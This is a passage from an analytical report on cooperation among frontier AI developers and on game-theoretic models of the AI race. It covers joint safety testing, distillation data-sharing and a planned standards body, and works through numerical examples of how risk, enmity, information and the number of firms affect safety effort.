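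The tests did not rank the two companies' safety. Each company knew its own models better than its rival's, and OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions. OpenAI saw the results mainly as support for research priorities it already had. It also concluded that common testing tools would make the tests easier to repeat. Rivals tend to accept this kind of interface standard.

Each company let a competitor publish unflattering results about its products, which is more than most firms would do. The commercial risk was still small, because the models were already on sale and neither company had to show the other an unreleased one. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 in early August, so the criticism applied to models it was replacing. Relations between the companies stayed commercial, and Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon after the tests, in a dispute over terms of use, according to a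 Techzine passage quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

### Data on copied models

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to share data on rivals that copy their models. Bloomberg reported the exchange on 6 April, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*. The copying method is distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers in bulk and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. It is normal for a company to distil its own models, but the three companies object to outsiders doing it against their terms of use. They use the Frontier Model Forum to exchange detection methods and evidence of violations.

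A company that wants to copy Claude can spread its questions over many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. If Anthropic finds the pattern and tells OpenAI and Google, they can look for it in their own traffic. Detection methods are therefore a good example of research with high spillover. All three companies also benefit from protecting one another's models, because a cheap imitation of Claude would compete with ChatGPT and Gemini too.

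Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting capabilities from its models, and OpenAI has made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. DeepSeek says its innovations are its own. The American companies also cite safety as a reason to stop the practice, because a copy may reproduce a model's skill at biology or hacking without the safeguards its developer added.

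That reason is plausible, but the companies would want to stop the copying even if every copy were safe. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit. The exchange probably strengthens the competitive position of all three participants at the expense of firms outside it.

### The collaboration of September 2026

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The work therefore began before the developers' leaders publicly endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. Lehane compared it to how airlines help each other on safety and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, although legal limits on talks between competitors are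 still debated.

The comparison with airlines is only partly convincing. A crash can put people off flying with any airline, so airlines have the same reason as AI developers to exchange warnings. But a report about an AI model's failure can reveal how its developer trained it, which could help a competitor build a better model. Airlines don't usually face that risk when they report a faulty part.

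The three companies were also planning a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would follow the model of FINRA, which US brokerage firms use to regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without it after the White House could not agree on a draft order. They hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

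Li Jia (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push to Set Up AI Safety Organisation*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that the plans for the organisation included rules for reporting safety incidents, support for outside testing before a release, and a system for certifying auditors. The working group had not decided whether the organisation would test models itself or how membership would work. The group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of evaluations.

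By the time of these reports, no company had visibly lost market share because of the collaboration. Consultation takes staff time, but the plan did not yet require any company to delay a model. Compulsory incident reports and testing would be more expensive. If all three leaders bore the same burden, they would keep their relative positions but could lose ground to other firms. Li reported that some people in the industry feared the leaders would instead gain an advantage, because they could write standards that newcomers would struggle to meet. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, also described widespread suspicion of the companies' motives.

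### Whether firms share only what is cheap

Sceptics can argue from these cases that firms share only when they lose little by it or when it protects their revenue. Firms lose little by reporting jailbreaks, the models in the 2025 tests were already public, and sharing information about copying protects sales. The 1988 model supports this suspicion, since firms that cooperate when spillovers are low earn higher profits while doing less research. According to Li, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that new bodies like it would solve much, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes set them up to respond to public worry about risk.

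The best reply to this objection is that a cheap warning can still be valuable. If describing a jailbreak costs one lab $10,000 and saves five others $500,000 of work each, the warning saves $2.5 million in total, and its low cost makes it easier to send. A selfish motive may also help the exchange last, because no firm has to rely on another's generosity. The objection only partly applies to the joint tests, since neither company protected its revenue by letting the other publish its models' faults.

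The sceptics are right that this sharing has limits, though. No developer in the four cases is known to have shared a method that would also strengthen a rival's models, or to have disclosed a flaw when doing so would delay its own release. Such findings could matter a great deal for safety, but developers in a race have the most reason to withhold them. An incident-reporting rule with real penalties would change that incentive, but the three companies had not said how their planned authority would enforce one.

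## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

A developer loses much more by slowing down than by warning a rival about a flaw. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement among American AI leaders that progress might soon have to slow, but that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the usual example, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, but both would be better off if both kept quiet. If the AI race has this structure, rivals have little reason to trust a developer's promise to slow down unless somebody enforces it. In some similar games, players have more reason to trust each other.

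### The common argument

The case for calling the race a prisoner's dilemma usually runs as follows.

1. Arriving first is worth far more than arriving second.
2. Safety work costs speed.
3. A rival will not match a developer's restraint.
4. So each developer races, although all of them would prefer that none did.

Arriving second has advantages too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a late mover can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that speed is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. But even if the race has no finishing line, each developer has a reason to speed up to stay ahead, as long as leading brings at least a moderate advantage. Developers also spend as if speed will be profitable. *Who Can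 Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Some of that computing will serve customers, and the investors could be wrong about how much winning is worth, but the commitments make it harder to slow down.

The claim that safety work slows developers down leaves out the time they can lose to an accident. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, acknowledge that small accidents could cause a public backlash and stall a hasty developer. Drug companies hurry to market without abandoning safety, and Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for failures. Those pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm could fall on people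 who never bought it, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

A rival might also match a developer's restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a developer may help create the behaviour it fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) found that only Washington seemed to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. It quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling the idea of racing at all costs "absurd".

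These appeals are weaker evidence than they look that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, because a player in one could sincerely ask everyone to stop and still race. Stronger evidence would show that a developer prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone while its rivals hold back.

The conclusion also depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is very small, developers may not want everyone to slow down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round and two safe players earn 1. Economists call this deadlock, because both players are happy to defect. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 if there is no disaster. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome only when the risk of losing everything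 exceeds about 13%. If the danger is very large, even a lone racer may regret racing.

### How the risk changes the game

In a simple model, two labs each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 50 points. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. If both race, neither gains a lead, so each gets 50. If there is a catastrophe, both get 0. The table shows the expected payoffs at different levels of risk.

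| Chance of catastrophe | Each lab if both hold back | Lone racer | Lab that holds back alone | Each lab if both race | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% if anyone races | 50 | 72 | 8 | 40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% if anyone races | 50 | 36 | 4 | 20 | Assurance game |
| 20% if one races, 90% if both do | 50 | 72 | 8 | 5 | Chicken |

If any racing brings a catastrophe with probability d, a lab that races alone has an expected payoff of 90(1 − d). This is more than the 50 from mutual restraint when d is below 4/9, or about 44%. Below that level, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, the game is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each lab does best by matching its rival's choice.

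The switch comes at a much lower risk if a catastrophe is worse than losing everything at stake in the race. If it counts as −400 instead of 0, a lone racer expects 90(1 − d) − 400d, which falls below 50 once the risk d passes about 8%. Two people who agree on the odds of a catastrophe can therefore disagree about which game the labs are playing if they disagree about how bad it would be. How much a lab would suffer from falling behind affects how much trust it needs before it holds back, but not the switching point.

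In the prisoner's dilemma, trusting the rival doesn't stop a lab from gaining by racing. At a risk of 20%, a lab that is certain its rival will hold back gets 72 points by racing and 50 by keeping its word, so a treaty needs penalties to work. An expected fine of more than 22 points for racing would make holding back the better choice if the rival also held back, and one of more than 32 would make it the better choice whatever the rival did.

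In the assurance game, a lab that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to race. When the risk, d, is 60%, the lab gets 50 if both hold back and only 36 if it races alone. But if the rival races, the lab gets 4 by holding back and 20 by racing too. Holding back therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the lab is at least 53% confident that its rival will do the same. The required confidence is 0.8(1 − d)/d, so it falls to 20% when the risk is 80%.

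A promise can help the labs in an assurance game, but it isn't enough. A lab that secretly expected to race would make the same promise, because its payoff is 36 if its rival believes the promise and 20 if its rival races too. A treaty would therefore have to let each lab check what the other was doing, but it would not need heavy fines.

Chicken is a game in which each player wants to press ahead if the other yields and to yield if the other presses ahead. Trust can make things worse here, because each lab prefers to race if it thinks the other is more than 12% likely to hold back. A believable promise of restraint therefore encourages the other lab to race. A lab that publicly commits to racing, perhaps by signing chip contracts it can't cancel, may force its rival to yield. If both labs make that commitment, they face a 90% risk.

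Chicken has two equilibria in which one lab races and the other holds back, and the labs may disagree about which to choose. If they randomise instead, each races 88% of the time and the chance of catastrophe is about 74%. A treaty could let one lab race and compensate the other, but the labs' combined payoff is higher if both hold back. An expected fine of more than 22 points for racing would be enough to make both hold back.

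The example is a game of chicken only if a second racer makes the race much more dangerous. If one racer creates a 20% risk, two must create a risk above 84%. That condition seems hard to meet, though it would be easier if falling behind were less bad for a developer.

### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, analyse companies that choose whether to develop AI responsibly. A company cooperates when its expected payoff from doing so is higher than its expected payoff from defecting, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. Five things make this more likely:

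- more confidence that the rival will cooperate
- a larger gain from mutual cooperation
- a smaller loss from cooperating alone
- a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperative rival
- a larger loss from mutual defection.

These factors suggest ways to change the game. In the assurance game above, a fund that raised the payoff for holding back alone from 4 to 14 would lower how confident a company must be that its rival will hold back, from 53% to 30%. Liability for accidents makes exploiting a rival less attractive, and outside inspection gives companies a reason to trust one another. Askell and colleagues recognise that in games like chicken, trust instead makes a company less likely to hold back.

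They also expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because a small gain in speed can then change who leads. By that reasoning, restraint became harder in July 2026, when six developers had models of similar strength.

Industries have had mixed success in policing themselves. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, with Responsible Care, a programme run by the chemical industry. Experts generally consider the nuclear institute more successful, possibly because a government regulator can monitor its programme and impose sanctions. That explanation would make sense if the companies were in something like a prisoner's dilemma.

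Two developers could cooperate on safety, for example by running the same tests, and still compete on price, features and capability. Evidence that such cooperation works is therefore only weak evidence that they would agree to slow down.

### When the danger outweighs the lead

Abraham and colleagues at RAND model two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still builds AGI first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, each loses an expected c from the extra danger.

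The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, the expected harm from the danger. The product is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, before subtracting that harm. Suppose first place (A) is worth 100, second place (B) is worth 20, and the slower country has a 20% chance of winning (x). The expected gain is then 0.3 × 80 = 24. If c is less than 24, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is more than 24, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, and the countries are in an assurance game.

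This model cannot produce a game of chicken, because in it a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list that as a limitation, along with the assumptions that both countries have the same payoffs and agree about the risks. They also leave out the possibility that arriving second is better.

In another version, the countries choose a pace and keep to it every round until one of them builds AGI. They also receive payoffs in each round before then, so restraint can be the better choice if it yields enough extra in those rounds. With the numbers above and a danger cost of 10, accelerating alone yields an extra 14 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint holds as long as it yields at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to yield at least 14 more per round.

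Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI looks distant. For companies, though, the earnings along the way may push in the other direction, since a developer that releases a stronger model tends to earn more from it straight away. (Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that watch and punish each other, which can support restraint if both care enough about later rounds.)

RAND published a second model in June 2026, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root finds that powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike all make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes risks that build up over time, such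 as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. The two RAND models differ on whether repeated play helps, but in both a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible.

Some writers think countries are already in an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a superintelligence powerful enough to be worth racing for would also be dangerous enough to make cooperation the better choice. The main problem is then to build confidence that the other side will cooperate. An essay in Fortune (2026) also compares global AI competition to a stag hunt, but because countries can gain more by cooperating on trade and policy than by acting alone.

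*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be before self-interested countries would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In the model, each of two countries either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses for maximum safety. The model expresses the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

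For two equally capable countries, with winner-takes-all stakes and little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds. A mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is at least 8.9 times as bad, each country would pause even if the other raced. Sharing the benefits lowers both thresholds, to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser gets 30% of the value of a safe win.

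The results are less encouraging when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then prefers to pause whatever its rival does. The rival prefers to race, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. It would match the leader's pause only if a catastrophe were at least 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good.

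Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, and they point to open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. None of these required a government to give up a lead, so they are fairly weak evidence that one would. Two members of the team also have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. In this model, two countries that pause still finish eventually, and one of them wins safely, so the pause is closer to a slow, careful race than to an indefinite ban.

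### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Two countries are close to deploying AGI worth V. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it fails, both countries lose D. If it succeeds, the follower gets a share S of the value and the leader gets the rest. Their expected payoffs are

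leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for both countries, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I / [(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.

Suppose AGI would be worth 50 to the leader and nothing to the follower, would cost 8 to deploy, and has an 80% chance of being safe. If it fails, each country loses 200. The leader expects 40 − 40 − 8 = −8, and the follower expects −40. Each country would rather deploy than let the other do so, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of AGI values where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 10 to 60, and it would run from 10 to 110 if the catastrophe were twice as bad.

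Tan's result is consistent with the finding of Abraham and colleagues that a large shared danger can support restraint. Tan compares leading with following when the rival is about to deploy, while Abraham and colleagues also ask whether a country would break a mutual agreement to hold back. The same cancellation happens in the assurance game above, where racing beats yielding to a racer at every level of risk below 100%. Yet in that game neither lab would want to race if it trusted the other to hold back. Tan's model therefore explains well why a race is hard to leave once it is under way, but it does not rule out an agreement that both sides trust.

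For the risk to cancel, the follower must also be unable to reduce it by staying out of the race. If a second racer makes a catastrophe more likely, as in chicken, the risk no longer cancels, and one player may yield because of it.

A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose a country in the example believes that its own AGI would be safe 80% of the time and its rival's only 70%. By going first, it expects to avoid an extra loss of 20. This exceeds the deployment cost of 8, so the country would deploy first even if the AGI were worth nothing. The motive is stronger when the country fears a larger catastrophe. Tan thinks it helps explain the behaviour of AI companies whose founders say they entered the race to make it safer.

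Tan also doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race, since a greater fear of catastrophe cancels out in the same way. A disaster would help only if it led to rules that changed the payoffs. One such rule would require a country to post a deposit and forfeit it if it deployed an AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D, or 400 in the example, to remove the problem completely, and Tan accepts that no country or company could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments. Sharing the prize also works, but in the example the follower would have to receive about 45% of it.

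### Countries and companies

Apart from the work of Askell and colleagues, the formal models discussed above mostly treat countries as the players. Abraham and colleagues assume that each government guides its companies, and Tan's players are sovereign states. These models' results therefore apply only partly to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The most helpful difference between companies and countries is that a government can change companies' payoffs through fines, licences or liability, which could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between countries could change the payoffs if their survival were at stake. Companies also have less to lose from coming second, because a developer that falls behind can still sell a cheaper model, while a country might fear for its independence. But companies that agree among themselves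 to slow down may face antitrust action, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks this risk could deter even useful cooperation.

There are also more companies than leading AI powers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes that cooperation is easier with few players and a large shared stake, as in a pause between two countries. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each lab races harder when there are more labs. Trust is also harder to establish with more rivals. If a developer thinks each of its five rivals has a 90% chance of holding back, independently of the others, it should expect only a 59% chance that all five will.

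Finally, a company may count less of the damage than a government would. If a company goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose only their investment, however many other people are harmed. In the 50-point example with a 20% risk of catastrophe, a company that counts the catastrophe as 0 is in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that counts it as −400 is in an assurance game and would prefer mutual restraint even to a lead. So two governments might be able to keep an agreement that their companies would break.

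## How competition moves effort from safety to speed

A developer that decides to race still has to decide how much safety work to do, and each test it skips brings the release date closer. Several models treat safety work as a matter of degree, and in most of them competition reduces it. Their results differ on whether safety improves when rivals know each other's strength and whether it declines further when more rivals join.

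### How much safety a lead can buy

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect that probability.

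Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing to that rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. The follower then compares two payoffs:

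- staying behind: (1 − e)s
- overtaking: just under s − Δ.

A rival gains nothing by overtaking the leader as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower would expect a payoff of 0.3 from staying behind and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. In equilibrium the follower sets its safety at 0.2, which puts it level with the leader, who wins the tie. The follower loses nothing by this, because it isn't going to build the AI, but it stops the leader from being more careful.

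A bigger lead or less enmity makes the race safer. In this example, the chance of disaster would be 80% if enmity were 1 and zero if it were 0.2 or less. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by sharing technology, building trust or merging projects. Ordinary business ties might also help a little. For example, SpaceX presumably minds Anthropic's success less because Anthropic is a paying customer.

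This race also becomes safer if the potential disaster is worse. If a disaster counted as −1 instead of 0, the same reasoning would let the leader choose a safety level of 0.8. In Tan's model, the size of a shared catastrophe deters nobody because countries can't change how dangerous their AGI is. Here, a follower can overtake only by making a disaster more likely, so the size of the disaster matters.

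Taken literally, the model implies that two evenly matched teams would do no safety work. Real developers do some. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, were running safety tests on each other's models in 2025 while competing closely. The model leaves out customers, regulators and the profits of finishing second, which all give a developer some reason to be careful. It is better for showing whether a change raises or lowers safety than for predicting the level of safety.

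### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, since dropping every precaution never gains a team more than 1. With n teams, the safety levels, each capped at 1, are:

- if no team knows any capability, even its own: µ/(en)
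- if each team knows only its own capability x: x/(en − e + 1)
- if every team knows every capability: Δ/e for the winner, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team.

The table shows the chance of disaster that follows when enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 5 | 5 teams, µ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
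| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In every column, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability. Such a team has an even chance of beating a single rival, so any precaution it drops is quite likely to hurt it. If two such teams start at full safety, with µ at 1, and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by 10 percentage points. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.05. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now 10 percentage points more likely to fail, so it also loses 0.05 and gains nothing overall. A team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is right behind, has much more reason to reduce safety.

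With five teams, a team loses only 0.02 from the same cut, because it has a one in five chance of winning. It keeps cutting until its safety falls to 0.4. More teams therefore usually make the race more dangerous, except when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

The paper's formulas only partly support its abstract's claim that danger grows the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. In the table, teams that know everyone's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own when µ is 1, but more dangerous when µ is 5.

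Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explained more fully when openness helps. They kept the two-team version of the model but added luck. If a team's performance is k = c − s, its chance of beating a rival with performance k′ is

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k − k′))).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the 2013 model.

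Learning a rival's capability has two opposite effects. Teams that find they are far apart compete less, because both expect the leader to win. Teams that find they are close cut safety sharply. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, the second effect was stronger when decisiveness was above about 6, so open capabilities were more dangerous than private ones. Below that, they were safer. This is because close rivals cut corners only when a tiny advantage decides the race and stop once luck matters more, whereas a team that only suspects it is weak changes its behaviour more slowly.

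Part of the original result still holds after this correction. Teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, are at least as safe as teams that know only their own. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to that state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. The field has surely moved away from that state since then. Testing firms now rank released models, although a developer can still hide unreleased ones.

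Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles of its own. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so better information might have prevented the rush. But the launch of the Sputnik satellite showed the Americans clearly that a close rival was ahead, and they launched their own satellite within four months. These cases show that beliefs about a rival can speed up a race, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because a country can build missiles quickly without building them carelessly.

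The same paper drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When enmity is 1, no team knows its capability, and the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, each team chooses half as much safety as before (unless the cap of 1 applies). Each team takes less care because part of the benefit now goes to a rival. This version fits AI developers better in one respect, because a company in second place still trains and sells powerful models.

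### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In the models so far, teams trade safety for speed directly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead has firms divide scarce resources between the two. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of doom (a catastrophe that hits everyone) but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

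A small example with the same elements as the paper but different equations shows how this can happen. Suppose n equal firms share the pool. If they put all their resources into speed, AGI would arrive at a rate of 0.4 a year, or after two and a half years on average. The chance that a firm's AGI causes a catastrophe equals v, the share of its resources the firm put into speed. The first firm to succeed gains 100 if its AGI is safe, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and firms discount the future at 10% a year.

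Firm i reaches AGI at a rate of aᵢ = 0.4vᵢ/n, and its expected payoff is

100 × [aᵢ(1 − vᵢ) − (a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ)] / (0.1 + a₁ + … + aₙ).

Each firm chooses the share that is best for it, given what the others choose. In equilibrium they all choose the same v, which solves

k(3 − 1/n)v² + [4 − k(1 − 1/n)]v − 1 = 0,

where k is the pool's arrival rate divided by the discount rate, or 4 in this case. The last two columns of the table show what happens if every firm's resources triple, which raises k to 12.

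| Firms | Chance of catastrophe | Average years to AGI | Each firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives | Chance of catastrophe, triple resources | Average years to AGI, triple resources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18.3% | 13.7 | +63 | 13.7% | 6.1 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 10.8 | +15 | 21.9% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 10.0 | 0 | 25.0% | 3.3 |
| 6 | 26.9% | 9.3 | −15 | 28.1% | 3.0 |

A firm with no rivals hurries only because it wants the prize sooner, but a firm with rivals also hurries to win the prize before they do. The more rivals it has, the larger the share of any increase in its chance of winning that comes from reducing theirs. In this example, most of the added danger comes from adding the second firm, and going from three firms to six adds only about two percentage points.

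### Racing for something nobody wants

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found a critical market size above which firms expect to lose from the arrival of AGI but race anyway. In smaller markets, firms expect to gain. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

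The critical size in the example is three firms. With six, each firm expects −7.6 from the race, after discounting for delay. A firm that dropped out while the other five raced as before would expect −12.7, because it would face nearly the same danger with no chance of the prize. If nobody raced, each would get 0. Tan's "suicide region" describes much the same trap for two countries, but here the number of competitors determines whether firms fall into it.

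The cutoff in the example is 2 + V/D firms, where V is the value of winning safely and D is a firm's loss from a catastrophe. If D is half of V, the cutoff is four firms. If D is twice V, three firms are already too many. Nobody can say confidently which side of the cutoff today's industry is on, because developers disagree about both values.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that it lowers the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the cutoff and raises it when the number is above. In the table, tripling resources lowers the risk with one or two firms, leaves it unchanged with three and raises it with six.

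With few firms, each looks forward to AGI and spends on speed partly because it is impatient. Extra resources bring AGI closer anyway, so impatience matters less and the firm can spend a larger share on safety. With many firms, each dreads AGI and goes slowly partly to delay it. Extra resources make the wait short whatever the firm does, so it gains less by holding back and spends a larger share on speed.

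A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few firms by leaving them less of it to use for safety. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. According to UChicago Harris, the paper also finds merit in a government AI project that puts safety first, because it could reach AGI more safely and encourage private firms to be more careful. Consolidation has drawbacks that a model of speed and safety doesn't capture, such as higher prices and concentrated power.

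### Why a racing firm may ask for rules

In the six-firm example, each firm would vote for a law limiting all six to spending 10% of their resources on speed, but none would adopt that limit alone. The law would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 27% to 10% and raise each firm's expected payoff from −7.6 to +1.4, although AGI would take about 25 years on average. If one firm adopted the limit by itself, its payoff would fall to −9.6.

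Firms can therefore support regulation out of self-interest, as Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, because shared limits ease the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. This would explain behaviour that otherwise looks hypocritical. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described the company's wish for outside restraint on the day GPT-6 Astra caught up with Claude.

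*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, gives nearly the same reason. It says each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist. The statement is decent evidence that people inside the companies see their position this way. It is weaker evidence that the companies would accept a binding limit, because it asks for tools to slow down rather than a slowdown, and employees don't set company policy.

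A less flattering explanation is that established firms want rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. The two motives are hard to tell apart, since a leading firm in the model also gains when it has fewer rivals, but the kind of rules a firm supports offers a clue. A firm that wants relief from the race should support limits on its own speed, while a firm that wants protection should prefer paperwork and licences that burden small competitors most.

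UChicago Harris reports that if one company convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Whether the first firm gains depends on how far it slows down, at least in the two-firm example. If it commits to spending 20% on speed instead of 23.2%, the other firm drops to 22.7% and both gain, though the first gains very little. If it commits to 10%, the other firm still spends 21.5% on speed, and the first ends up worse off than if it had made no commitment.

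### When more rivals make a race safer

In the model in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), two competitors are the worst case, and each additional one makes everybody more careful. The paper on AGI, which Polborn co-wrote a year later, reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors.

The players in that model choose how loosely to restrain a technology, such as how much an AI may do on its own. Looser restraint makes a player's technology stronger. But if any player loosens restraint past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Polborn's historical example is the fear among Manhattan Project scientists that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The laws of physics determined whether that could happen, so the answer was the same for the Americans and the Germans.

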